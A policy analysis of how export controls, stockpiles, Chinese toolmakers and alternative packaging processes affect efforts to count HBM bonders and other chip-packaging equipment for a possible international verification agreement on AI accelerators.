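AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) claims that the 2024 controls do not target hybrid bonding equipment. The bureau's announcement is consistent with this, but a bonder may need a licence even if no entry names it. The wider range includes older categories of general chipmaking equipment, so ASMPT would probably need a licence to sell a hybrid bonder to a Footnote 5 company. Besi, the market leader, generally would not need an American licence, because it exports from the Netherlands. Its partner Applied Materials is American and directly subject to the controls, so a Chinese fab would probably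 find a complete Kinex system harder to buy than Besi's bonder alone.

It is less clear how export controls apply to thermocompression (TC) bonders. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the controls restrict the sale of Hanmi's HBM3 bonders to China, yet Hanmi has Chinese customers. Those customers may be buying older models or machines for other kinds of packaging. The wider rule applies to only one category of South Korean exports, so a South Korean company would need to know which category its machine belonged to.

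CXMT was not on the Entity List when AI Frontiers published its analysis in February 2026, so the wider rule did not apply to its purchases. It was on a narrower list that bars only the Department of War from doing business with the companies named. AI Frontiers attributes CXMT's absence from the Entity List to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which it says gets 45% of its revenue from China. The bureau considered adding CXMT to the Entity List in 2025 but seems to have dropped the idea during trade talks.

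### What Chinese companies bought in advance

The bureau issued the HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until 31 December to comply. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies bought 7 million Samsung HBM stacks in that month, probably worth more than $1 billion. American officials had signalled for nine months that controls were coming, and Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled 6 million stacks from Samsung. Some HBM also reached China inside other products after the controls began.

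Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators uses eight stacks, so the 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million of them, before any losses. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 accelerators in 2026 with older foreign HBM. At eight stacks each, these would use about 3.4 million stacks, roughly a quarter of the total.

A count of bonders in China would have missed this memory, because Chinese companies bought it in advance as stacks that Samsung had already assembled. At the bonder speed assumed earlier, about 30 machines would need a full year to build 13 million eight-die stacks.

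Samsung's sales records could still help an inspector, since they show the most HBM stacks each direct customer could have left from Samsung. An agreement would therefore have to require countries to declare their accelerators, bonders and unused HBM when it took effect. The inspector could then compare the declaration with Samsung's deliveries and the number of accelerators the buyer had made since receiving them.

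Companies had until 31 December to comply with most of the new tool controls, and Chinese chipmakers had already been stockpiling tools. According to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, but would then struggle to expand production or move to newer generations of memory. This fits Wang and colleagues' forecast that CXMT's HBM capacity will keep growing quickly through 2027. The controls might therefore not limit CXMT's HBM output much until about three years after they took effect.

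Estimates of how much HBM those tools will produce vary widely. AI Frontiers' best guess is that Chinese manufacturers can make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 accelerators. These two figures are consistent only if "dies" means stacks. At eight stacks per accelerator and the article's 70% yield, 7 million stacks would be enough for about 610,000 accelerators. Seven million single dies, assembled into eight-die stacks, would be enough for fewer than 80,000. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Huawei accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026 is between the two.

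### Denying a tool and knowing where it is

The stockpiles are a serious failure for a policy of denial but a less serious one for tracking, because a toolmaker that delivered 50 etchers to CXMT in 2024 should still have a record of all 50. That record doesn't show an inspector which machines are running, and the December 2024 rule does little to help. When the intended owner takes an exported tool from a Chinese warehouse and installs it in the plant it was meant for, the move does not count as a transfer. The owner needs no new licence, so stockpiled tools can go into use without the bureau knowing.

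Denial can also make tracking harder. The rule lists warning signs that a supplier has to investigate before making a sale or servicing a machine. These include requests to service a machine that may have reached its owner without a required licence, or one that has been modified for more advanced production. Refusing service makes sense if the aim is to stop the plant, but the supplier's engineers then lose a chance to see the machine. An inspector would prefer that they go, provided they report what they find.

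Other warning signs show how much a supplier can learn from an order:

- A distributor with no factory orders a machine that the supplier normally customises for the user or installs itself.
- A new customer has the same senior managers or technical leaders as a company on the Entity List.
- A new customer wants equipment that the supplier designed for a company now on the Entity List.
- The customer's building is physically connected to one where advanced chip production takes place.

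The last of these warnings would be relevant to memory packaging, because contractors sometimes work next door to the DRAM maker they serve, as two do at CXMT's plant in Hefei. If a bridge or tunnel connected a contractor's building to one where CXMT made advanced DRAM, a toolmaker would have to treat the two buildings as a single facility unless it could show otherwise. If a street separated the buildings and nothing connected them, this warning would not apply, though a supplier might still have other reasons for suspicion.

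The part of the rule that most resembles supplier tracking is an exception for factories that are on the Entity List but don't currently make advanced chips. Suppliers can sell them certain less sensitive equipment without a licence if they report on it:

| When | What the supplier tells the bureau |
|---|---|
| 45 days before shipping | The buyer's name and address, the item, its price and the expected shipping date |
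| Within 30 days of installation | That the chipmaking equipment is in place |
| Every year | That the factory is not using it to make advanced chips |
| Within one business day of finding out | That the factory has started to use it for advanced chips |

These reports track a machine from order to installation, and then every year afterward. The bureau expected to receive 306 advance notices, 306 installation reports and 102 annual confirmations a year. For comparison, the industry probably buys about 200 HBM bonders a year. A government office can evidently plan for this much paperwork, but the forecast doesn't show that suppliers have reported accurately or that anyone has visited the factories.

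Only one company was eligible for the exception when the rule took effect, and suppliers can't use it for the most sensitive tools. The bureau therefore receives its most detailed reports about less sensitive tools. A treaty would have to require the same reports for HBM bonders and via tools. It would also need serial numbers, which the bureau's summary of the advance notice does not mention, and inspectors who could check the reports on site.

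Even if the reports were complete, people would have to read them. AI Frontiers describes the bureau's enforcement as badly short of resources and supports a request to raise the bureau's budget by 60%, to $303 million. A treaty inspectorate that covered only packaging machines would have far fewer items to track than the bureau, which polices chips, software and many other products.

### Approved packaging companies

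The next rule concerned packaging companies directly. It followed a case in which Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered dies from TSMC as if they were for its own products and passed them to Huawei. TSMC made about $500 million of wafers for Sophgo, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026). TechInsights discovered the diversion in October 2024 by examining Huawei's accelerators.

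The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a customer could order dies just below the warning level of 50 billion transistors and have another company combine them into a restricted accelerator. A foundry can find this hard to prevent because it may never see the finished product. Even a foundry that packages the dies itself may not be allowed to study the customer's confidential design. The bureau wanted measures that companies could check for themselves. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can work out the total transistor count with the company that packages the dies.

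Under this January 2025 rule, foundries and contract packaging firms (OSATs) must presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14 nm or more advanced process is a restricted accelerator. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* sets out the three ways to overcome this presumption. An approved or authorised designer can confirm that the chip is below the performance limit. A foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and verify the number of transistors, or an approved OSAT can do so.

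The bureau publishes the names of approved OSATs, which have to apply and pass a government review. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, they must confirm that a finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, whether or not it has HBM. A package without HBM can have up to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. If an OSAT put a customer's two dies with 20 billion transistors each in one package, the total of 40 billion would be too high in 2026, even though each die alone would qualify.

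This is the closest existing equivalent to verification by packaging companies. It relies on the OSAT, which handles every component of the accelerator and can see whether there is any HBM. But the OSAT certifies only what kind of chip is in the package, and an inspector would also need to know how many packages it made. PolicyRisk describes quarterly reports by foundries on the chips they make for authorised designers, but it mentions no similar duty for OSATs.

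An agreement could build on the attestations by having each OSAT report monthly totals of packages, logic dies and HBM stacks. Inspectors could compare these totals with the foundry's deliveries, much as they would compare wafers and packages at a single CoWoS plant. But this would cover only declared OSATs. To find a hidden packaging line, inspectors would have to look for missing dies, memory or machines.

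### Do the packaging rules still apply?

For more than a year it was unclear whether companies had to follow the January 2025 rule. Its worldwide licence requirement came from another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, warned that a foundry might conclude it no longer had to check its customers, but said that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule.

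The Bureau of Industry and Security had continued to run the system in the meantime. In April 2026, it gave designers until the end of the year to apply for approval and predicted that about 20 more would get it (*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026).

On 19 November 2026, a new rule formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule and replaced it with a separate worldwide licence requirement. Foundries and OSATs now need a licence to export certain advanced chips to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised.

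Approved OSATs can still provide attestations, but fewer customers can use them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the attestations no longer overcome the presumption for designers based, or with an ultimate parent company based, in China, other restricted countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These designers generally have to obtain approved or authorised status instead. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that designers from some friendly countries, including Israel, can't qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

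The bureau has thus come to rely more on vetting the designer and less on checking the package. That may be sensible for export controls, since the bureau can refuse to deal with a designer it doesn't trust. It would not work for a treaty in which China was a full member, because inspectors would have to verify chips by Chinese designers whether or not they trusted the designers. The earlier system of measuring what is in the package is a more useful model for such a treaty.

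The November rule also introduced a report on finished chips. A supplier doesn't need the new licence for those five countries if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, but it must report each month what it sent, how many, and to whom. This would give the bureau a running count of accelerators going to American companies there, though the bureau has no equivalent count for the machines that package them.

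### Controls that change with trade policy

Since 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security has loosened or postponed other controls. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell China Nvidia's H200 accelerator and similar chips. An H200 comes with its own HBM, so a Chinese company that buys one gets advanced memory without importing separate stacks. According to AI Frontiers, the change was partly meant to draw customers away from Huawei.

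The rule on affiliates has been on hold for longer. Before the rule, a subsidiary that was not on the Entity List could often buy goods that its listed parent could not. The bureau published the rule in September 2025, extending the parent's restrictions to any foreign company that is at least half owned by listed companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that listed companies' stakes are added together, so two stakes of 30% and 20% would be enough.

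In November 2025, the bureau suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade agreement with China. The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, but the day before, the bureau extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The new date matches an extension of the trade truce between the United States and China. The rule will come back into force after 10 January unless the bureau acts again.

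The affiliates rule would make toolmakers check who owns the company placing an order, and inspectors could use the same information. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei operates several fabs through affiliated companies, and a register that listed only those companies' names would not connect them to Huawei. But the rule depends on ownership and does not automatically cover a company that Huawei controls without owning half of it. A treaty register should therefore record who controls each plant as well as who owns it. Toolmakers would need to collect this information continuously, because a machine sold while the rule was suspended could run for years before anyone checked who owned or controlled the buyer.

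## China's own bonders and packaging tools

Export controls and Beijing's own policies both encourage Chinese companies to build their own packaging machines. Chinese authorities typically reject plans for new fabs unless at least half the equipment will come from Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*. They grant waivers only for advanced lines that need tools no Chinese company makes. Even if Chinese-made machines are worse than the imports they replace, foreign toolmakers have no record of who buys them.

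China still has many foreign suppliers, so its progress is an imperfect test of what a country can build without them. World Journal's *中國半導體設備商營收飆高、毛利率卻驟降* (2026) reports that China's direct imports of American chipmaking equipment fell 34% in 2025, to $2 billion. But imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia doubled to $3.4 billion. Chinese toolmakers can therefore study recent foreign machines and buy foreign parts. A country under a stricter embargo would probably progress more slowly.

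### What Chinese toolmakers offer

Chinese firms have advanced furthest with machines that resemble the ones they already sold for making wafers.

| Machine | Chinese makers | Stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep etchers | AMEC, Naura | On sale; number in HBM lines unknown |
| Via plating tools | Naura | Launched in 2026 |
| Polishers | Hwatsing | Delivered to a Chinese HBM line |
| Grinders | Hwatsing | First delivery of a new model in the first half of 2026 |
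| Hybrid bonders | Naura, Nuohe Jianwei, Piotech, Maxwell | Naura reports volume orders; Nuohe Jianwei is in customer trials; the others' progress is unclear |
| TC bonders | Unclear | Chinese companies were still seeking South Korean machines in 2026 |
| Temporary bonders | Unclear | Unclear |

AMEC, China's leading maker of etchers, already sells machines for through-silicon vias. ETNews's *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* (2026) reports that a major Chinese customer is testing AMEC's plasma dicing tool, which cuts wafers into dies. AMEC wants to cover at least 70% of the types of equipment used in advanced packaging within five years, partly by buying other companies. In December 2025 it announced plans to buy a Hangzhou polisher maker, according to UDN's *刻蝕高階產品新增付運量提升明顯 中微公司2025年營收、淨利增超三成*. AMEC sold 9.83 billion yuan of etchers in 2025, but that total doesn't show how many were for vias.

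Naura, China's largest toolmaker, can supply tools for more of the via process. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (2026) says Naura has adapted its etching, deposition and cleaning tools for HBM, though it was unclear in January whether any memory maker had qualified them for mass production. Naura also launched a via plating tool this year, so a memory maker could now buy the equipment to etch, line and fill vias from one Chinese company.

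Hwatsing's polishers provide the clearest evidence of Chinese equipment reaching an HBM line. ETNews reports that Hwatsing has delivered some of its advanced polishers to an HBM line at an unnamed major Chinese memory maker. Hwatsing's new 12-inch grinder for advanced memory is at an earlier stage. A first delivery doesn't show that the grinder can thin wafers reliably in volume production, because it often begins a long trial.

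SiCarrier is harder to assess. It grew out of a Huawei engineering department in 2022, and Patel and colleagues say that Huawei created it to copy foreign tools. *百億人民幣訂單在手！深圳孕育的半導體巨龍新凱來 成立三年估值近1000億* (陳, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the company claimed more than 10 billion yuan of orders. SiCarrier's customers include SMIC and the flash memory maker YMTC. The article describes equipment for making wafers and mentions no bonder. SiCarrier might adapt its tools for vias, but its orders are not evidence that it can stack memory.

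The evidence on Chinese-made TC bonders is mostly indirect. ETNews lists no TC bonder among the packaging tools of Naura, AMEC and Hwatsing. Chinese memory makers were seeking Hanmi's bonders in 2025, and a Chinese foundry asked for Hanmi's interposer bonders in 2026. This suggests that Chinese machines had not yet displaced imports, but smaller Chinese firms may have bonders in customer trials.

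CXMT's choice of process could affect how good a Chinese bonder needs to be. Wang and colleagues say it is debatable whether CXMT uses the film process or MR-MUF, which works with a less capable bonder but requires moulding equipment. State investors from Hefei, CXMT's home city, already control Wenyi Technology, a Chinese maker of chip-moulding equipment.

Temporary bonders are probably easier to copy than hybrid bonders, because they join a wafer to a blank carrier and don't have to line up thousands of tiny contacts. Until there is better evidence on how far Chinese toolmakers have progressed, inspectors should not treat the records of EV Group, SUSS and Tokyo Electron as complete.

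### Naura buys a hybrid bonder company

Naura launched its die-to-wafer hybrid bonder, the HPD30, in March 2026. In its half-year report, the company said that a customer had finished testing the machine and that it had won volume orders, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* (2026). ETNews, covering the same report, says only that the bonder had entered use at a customer. Neither account names the customer or gives the number of machines. Naura has also launched a wafer-to-wafer model.

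In October Naura agreed to buy Nuohe Jianwei, a Beijing start-up that makes hybrid bonders for HBM and stacked logic, for 405 million yuan. Naura says Nuohe Jianwei's machines align parts with nanometre-level precision and that customers have placed repeat orders. But the start-up has not reached mass production, has little revenue and lost 29.9 million yuan in 2025, so the repeat orders may have been for a few trial machines. The price is only about 30% above the value of the start-up's net assets, which seems low for a company with a proven bonder in a fast-growing market.

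It is unclear why Naura needed a second hybrid bonder if its own had already passed a customer's tests. The HPD30 may be less mature than the half-year report implies, or Naura may have wanted the start-up's engineers and patents. The purchase shows that Naura expects enough demand to justify another investment. Export controls have left China few ways to make transistors smaller, so stacking chips more densely is one of the remaining routes to better performance (Hsiao, 2026, *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*). Huawei calls this approach its "Tau scaling law".

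Maxwell has reportedly developed a hybrid bonder for stacking DRAM, but it is also unknown whether the tool is ready for production. U-Precision offers equipment for HBM packaging, though it is unclear exactly which tools.

### XMC's planned memory line

XMC, a foundry in Wuhan, planned to make HBM with hybrid bonding well before the larger memory makers expected to need the technique. It invited bids for 16 sets of equipment to process 3,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese foundry XMC aims to produce HBM memory*. The project would use bonding technology from YMTC, which controlled XMC at the time. YMTC has bonded whole wafers in mass production for years, but for flash memory rather than HBM.

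The number of bonders XMC would need depends on how it stacks the dies. If each wafer yields 500 dies, 3,000 wafers a month would supply 18 million dies a year. XMC would need about six die-to-wafer bonders if each handled 3.5 million dies a year, as assumed earlier, which would leave ten sets of equipment for the other steps. If it bonded whole wafers, one or two bonders might be enough. Counting bonders without knowing their type could therefore be misleading, even if the line's capacity were public.

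Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) says that the line had been under construction since February 2024 and that nobody had confirmed production by late November 2026. That is nearly three years, about as long as Besi's main Taiwanese customer took to reach acceptable yields with logic dies. In January 2026 XMC had reportedly bought suitable equipment but was still developing its via process. It also needed a source of DRAM dies designed for HBM, which CXMT could supply.

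XMC's links to YMTC have also weakened. DIGITIMES's *YMTC Holdings exits XMC as state-backed Optics Valley investor takes control* (2026) reports that YMTC's parent company agreed to sell its 39% stake in XMC to a Wuhan investment company. XMC left YMTC's control in July, and it is unclear how much of YMTC's bonding technology XMC can still use.

Another Wuhan project could help Chinese toolmakers more broadly. On 30 September 2026, Hubei Xingchen Technology opened what Chinese sources call the country's first volume line for 3D packaging, according to *На родине пандемии COVID-19 запустили первую в Китае серийную линию 3D-упаковки чипов* (2026). The line should eventually be able to test 30 to 40 sets of Chinese equipment and materials while making small batches of 40 to 50 types of chip. The company expects it to reach about 20,000 wafers a month by the first quarter of 2027. Toolmakers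 often struggle to get busy factories to try unproven machines, so a shared line could shorten their trials.

### Company claims, orders and teardowns

Most public information about Chinese packaging tools comes from their makers. A listed company's half-year report is usually better evidence than a trade-show announcement, because the company can face penalties for misleading investors. But terms such as "verification" and "volume orders" have no standard meaning, so a "verified" machine might have passed a test on a few wafers and still break down too often for production.

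Orders show that Chinese fabs are buying a lot of Chinese equipment. The Japanese bank Nomura visited six toolmakers in November 2026, and UDN's *陸半導體設備廠訂單爆滿 2029年可能再擴產* gives its findings:

| Company | Orders expected in 2026 | Growth from 2025 | Role of memory makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | About 40 billion yuan | 67% | About 40% of orders |
| Piotech | About 16 billion yuan | More than 100% | About 60% of orders |
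| Hwatsing | About 12 billion yuan | About 120% | Two customers provide over half of revenue |

These totals cover every kind of tool the companies sell, and most of the equipment probably makes ordinary chips, so an inspector couldn't use the totals to estimate the number of bonders or via tools. Piotech told Nomura that CXMT's HBM expansion would add dozens of process steps and increase demand for equipment, but this is a forecast from a company that hopes to sell the equipment.

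Competition makes revenue an even worse guide to the number of machines. World Journal reports that some Chinese toolmakers offer steep discounts or give machines away to get them into fabs. A free machine can make as many chips as an expensive one, so an inspector would need delivery records as well as accounts. These offers also make an order weaker evidence of quality than it would be if the customer paid full price.

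Teardowns avoid some of these problems because engineers can examine a finished chip without relying on its maker's claims. Tom's Hardware reports that TechInsights has described YMTC's process as a leading implementation of hybrid bonding. Samsung's decision to license YMTC's bonding patents in February 2025 is further outside evidence that the technology works. But neither fact shows who built YMTC's bonders. Austrian and Japanese machines can also bond wafers, and similar bonders may leave joints that look much the same.

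A teardown of a Chinese HBM stack could show whether the joints were soldered or hybrid-bonded and how well the dies lined up, but not whether a Chinese machine made the joints. To find that out, an inspector would need to visit the production line or obtain reliable purchase records.

### What is hard to copy

Besi's hybrid bonder places dies to within about 100 nanometres. An aluminium arm 300 millimetres long grows by about 70 nanometres if it warms by a hundredth of a degree. The stage that carries the wafer therefore needs stable materials, close temperature control and sensors that continuously measure its position. The machine must also control rotation, because turning a die 20 millimetres wide a thousandth of a degree too far moves its edges by about 170 nanometres.

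The optics have to compare marks on two surfaces that face each other. Some designs use infrared light, which passes through silicon. Others point one camera up at the die and another down at the wafer, but engineers then have to keep the two precisely calibrated. TC bonders can tolerate larger alignment errors, but their heads have to heat and cool quickly without bending or drifting sideways.

A company that takes a foreign bonder apart can measure its parts, but it can't recover the previous owner's process settings, such as how long to polish a wafer, how strong to make the plasma, and how long a die can be left before bonding. Dongxing Securities' *混合键合设备* (2026) lists alignment, speed, defects, heat, warping and incompatible materials among the obstacles to mass production, so a more accurate bonder would not solve all of them.

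China is better placed to supply equipment for the other steps in an integrated system like Kinex. Naura already makes cleaning and plasma equipment, and Hwatsing makes polishers. They would still have to make the machines work together and keep them clean enough.

Some Chinese tools also contain foreign parts. Patel and colleagues say that Swiss companies such as VAT Group can still supply Chinese toolmakers with critical chamber equipment, because Switzerland has no matching controls. Guoli, a Chinese component maker, said in 2025 that SiCarrier planned to replace foreign components entirely, so SiCarrier's machines probably still contained some then. It is less clear where Chinese companies get the stages, cameras and heads for their bonders.

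An agreement could require foreign parts makers to report their sales, but those records would be more useful for some parts than others. Vacuum components go into etchers and deposition tools for every kind of chip, so a large order would reveal little about HBM. An order for an unusually accurate stage designed for a bonder would reveal much more. Chinese firms could try to avoid detection by making the stage themselves or taking one from an old machine.

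### Compared with lithography machines

Packaging tools are generally easier to copy than advanced lithography machines. A lithography machine must align successive layers to within a few nanometres while processing hundreds of wafers an hour, and it needs very precise lenses or mirrors. A hybrid bonder can tolerate alignment errors tens of times larger and doesn't need to print a pattern. Etchers and polishers are closer still to equipment that Chinese companies already sell in volume.

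YMTC's newest fab illustrates the difference. Tom's Hardware reported in April 2026 that more than half of the fab's equipment is Chinese, and that Naura supplies etching tools for flash chips with more than 300 layers. But the fab still depends on imported lithography. According to the same article, the immersion machine that SMIC was testing was years away from volume manufacturing. Li later reported that domestic production had begun, which suggests faster progress, although building the first machines is easier than running a large fleet reliably.

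Packaging can also use much coarser lithography. According to UDN's *陸國產曝光機跨大步 芯上微裝0.35微米設備獲訂單*, a company that split from the Chinese lithography firm SMEE sells machines for advanced packaging and has won orders for a 0.35-micrometre machine designed for power and radio chips. The finest wires on an interposer can be 0.8 micrometres wide, so China could probably print interposers without foreign lithography machines long before it could make leading-edge logic without them.

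### Know-how that has already moved

Chinese manufacturers have also acquired knowledge that no equipment register would record. Patel and colleagues say that Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron taught CXMT parts of the manufacturing process. CXMT also recruited heavily in South Korea and Taiwan, and South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. Much of this experience is with ordinary DRAM, so it may help CXMT more with making the dies than with stacking them.

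Chinese companies have also gained access to packaging technology through contracts. In 2016 AMD sold an 85% stake in its packaging plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu for about $371 million. The sale included a licence to AMD's technology. According to Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, the licence is free, permanent and irrevocable, and it remains in force even if AMD sells its remaining stake. The joint ventures that run the plants can use the technology to serve other customers, but only at those two sites.

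Wilcox argues that the licence gives Tongfu a foundation for packaging AI chips. Later export controls can't take back what Tongfu has already learned. A 2016 document lists Huawei's chip design subsidiary as an important Tongfu customer. But Wilcox found no public record of Tongfu using AMD's technology for anyone other than AMD, and Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

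The licence is also of limited use for HBM. It covers the processes AMD used at the two plants at the time of the sale, which joined processors to substrates. It gives Tongfu neither a hybrid bonder nor a method for stacking memory, and TSMC still packages AMD's own MI300X accelerator. But engineers who learned to handle large dies and limit warping at those plants could use some of that experience elsewhere, whatever the contract allows. Tongfu would then need less help from foreign suppliers to install new equipment, so those suppliers would have fewer chances to see what it was doing.

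### When foreign records become a minimum

Once Chinese firms supply some of the machines, foreign ledgers no longer give their total number:

machines in China = foreign deliveries − machines scrapped or exported + Chinese deliveries

Suppose foreign ledgers show 60 TC bonders in China, none of which has been scrapped or exported. If each can place 3.5 million dies a year, together they could place at most 210 million. If Chinese toolmakers had delivered another 30 bonders of the same speed, the maximum would be 315 million. The ledgers would still give a minimum fleet size of 60, but they wouldn't give a minimum output, because some of the machines might be idle or in storage.

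The dates below are estimates of when inspectors should stop treating foreign records as a nearly complete count.

| Machine | Foreign records become a minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deep etchers, via plating tools and polishers | Already | Chinese firms sell all three, and Hwatsing has supplied an HBM line |
| Grinders | About 2027 | Hwatsing first delivered its new model in the first half of 2026 |
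| Hybrid bonders | About 2027 | Naura reported volume orders in 2026 |
| TC bonders | Between late 2027 and the end of 2029 | Estimated from Hanwha's development time |
| Temporary bonders | From the start of an agreement | Chinese progress is unclear, and the machine is probably easier to copy |

The date when China could have its own TC bonders is the least certain. Hanwha took about five years to develop a bonder and win its first contract from SK Hynix. At that pace, a Chinese company that began in October 2022, when the first broad export controls arrived, would reach the same point in late 2027, and one that began after the HBM controls of December 2024 would reach it at the end of 2029. China could have a bonder sooner if a company started earlier or if the government accepted a slow and unreliable machine.

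The count of hybrid bonders might become incomplete in 2027. That could be well before the missing machines affect HBM output, because large memory makers may not use hybrid bonding in volume until about 2030. The missing machines could matter earlier for stacked logic, since a few bonders can join the logic dies for a large number of accelerators.

CXMT's new HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, could provide better evidence about TC bonders. If the plant opens with mainly South Korean and Singaporean bonders, the range above would look reasonable. If it opens with Chinese bonders and reaches acceptable yields, foreign suppliers' records would already be a poor guide.

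An agreement could make the count more complete by requiring Chinese toolmakers to declare their deliveries and letting inspectors check serial numbers at their factories. Inspectors might also ask for the waivers that Beijing grants to new fabs, which would show where China still considers imports necessary. Naura and AMEC are listed companies, so inspectors could compare their declarations with the sales and parts purchases in their published accounts. A covert programme would have more reason to use an unlisted supplier with close ties to its customer, as SiCarrier has with Huawei.

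## Packaging processes that do not need the tracked tools

Even a complete count of foreign and Chinese machines could miss some accelerators, because manufacturers can sometimes switch to a process that needs different equipment. They already use several such processes commercially, to stack memory and to join it to logic dies.

### Placing dies first and melting the solder later

SK Hynix's reflow process (MR-MUF) requires less of the bonder than the film process does, so a manufacturer might be able to use a simpler machine. *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes how SK Hynix engineers stacked eight memory dies on a base die. A machine dips each die in flux and places it without bonding pressure, and then the whole stack goes into the oven. Ordinary flip-chip bonders also dip and place dies.

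The main difficulty is that thin dies bend in the oven, which can lift some bumps off their pads. The engineers found that all the joints formed if the dies bent by no more than 20 micrometres either way. They raised this limit to 30 micrometres by placing one layer across the whole wafer before starting the next, instead of finishing each stack in turn. Neighbouring dies tend to bend in the same direction, and the new order mixed dies of different shapes within each stack. A manufacturer could use this order without buying a better bonder.

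The finished stacks ran 14°C cooler than film-bonded ones, which Lee and colleagues attribute to their larger number of metal bumps. ServeTheHome reports that an SK Hynix presentation lists higher thermal resistance as a drawback of the reflow process, but the presentation may have compared the two processes with the same number of bumps. The temperature measurements suggest that a manufacturer using reflow would not have to accept hotter memory.

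With an ordinary flip-chip bonder, the manufacturer would not need a thermocompression (TC) bonder, but it would still need the tools for vias, thinning and temporary bonding. It would probably lose some yield, especially in taller stacks with thinner dies. It's hard to say how much, because SK Hynix has shipped reflow-stacked HBM since 2019 but still buys TC bonders. Lin reports that SK Hynix can use the process for stacks of up to 16 dies, but that doesn't show that anyone could do so with a cheaper machine.

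This substitution could matter in China. Chen and Li report in *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 with the reflow process in 2026, although Wang and colleagues consider its choice of process debatable. If CXMT does use reflow, a ledger showing few TC bonders at its packaging plants would not prove that the plants were stacking little memory.

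### Bonding whole memory wafers

A memory maker could also avoid placing individual dies by bonding whole wafers together. Kioxia of Japan and YMTC already make flash memory this way in volume, according to *Kioxia, YMTC jump ahead with wafer-bonded NAND in volume production* (NewMaxx, 2025). *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures* (Dhavaleswarapu, 2024), a presentation by a packaging engineer at AMD, lists three-layer image sensors and an eight-layer DRAM from Tezzaron, a small American company. The DRAM shows that eight layers are technically possible, but the presentation gives no yield or cost figures.

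The manufacturer would not need TC bonders or die-to-wafer hybrid bonders. It could often do without temporary bonders too, because the lower wafer can support the upper one during grinding. It would still need wafer-to-wafer bonders, polishers, grinders and tools for making vias.

Bonding whole wafers together would not reduce bandwidth. Dhavaleswarapu gives 200,000 to 500,000 connections per square millimetre for bonded wafers, compared with 12,000 to 30,000 for single dies bonded to a wafer. The problem is yield, because the manufacturer can't leave bad dies out of the stacks. At the 35% yield that Wang and colleagues estimate for CXMT's HBM3, only about one eight-layer stack in 4,400 would have no bad die. Spare memory cells could make some of the other stacks usable, but CXMT would need much better wafers before this process was practical.

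The dies would also need redesigning. In the SK Hynix stack, the base die measures 10.8 by 9.8 millimetres and the memory dies 10.5 by 9.5. Wafer-to-wafer bonding requires dies of equal size, so the memory dies would need to be about 6% larger in area.

Another option is to bond a DRAM wafer directly to a logic wafer, which removes both the HBM stack and the interposer. According to a claim published in Semiconductor Digest, this gives a delay of 40 to 80 clock cycles, versus 150 to 300 for HBM. The weakness of this approach is its low capacity. At 16 gigabits per 110 square millimetres, one layer of DRAM covering an 800-square-millimetre logic die would hold about 15 gigabytes, roughly as much as a single eight-die HBM stack.

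### Memory without vias

A manufacturer can connect stacked DRAM with wires instead of vias. Kulicke and Soffa sells machines that build vertical wires, using a variant of the wire bonding that has connected chips to their packages for decades. Using these wires would remove the need for deep etchers, via plating tools and TC bonders. The company promotes the wires as a cheap way to make denser memory but gives no bandwidth figures. A wire takes up much more room than a via, so wires are unlikely to provide the thousands of connections in an HBM stack.

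Huawei's Ascend 950PR appears to use memory other than HBM, which would remove the HBM stacking step. Epoch AI puts the chip's memory bandwidth at 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the older Ascend 910C, which also has 128 gigabytes of memory.

### Organic interposers

TSMC's CoWoS-R replaces the silicon interposer with layers of polymer and copper. The manufacturer typically coats a carrier with polymer, opens small holes in it, plates copper wires on top and repeats the process. It then attaches the dies and removes the carrier. TSMC has made these interposers in volume since 2023.

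The wires are at least 2 micrometres wide and 2 micrometres apart, so a layer can hold up to 250 of them per millimetre. According to SemiWiki, the wires in CoWoS-L's silicon bridges are 0.4 micrometres wide and 0.4 micrometres apart, which allows 1,250 per millimetre. Designers can partly make up the difference by adding layers, and Chip Scale Review (2023) explains that HBM connections over the coarser type of wiring need more layers and traces.

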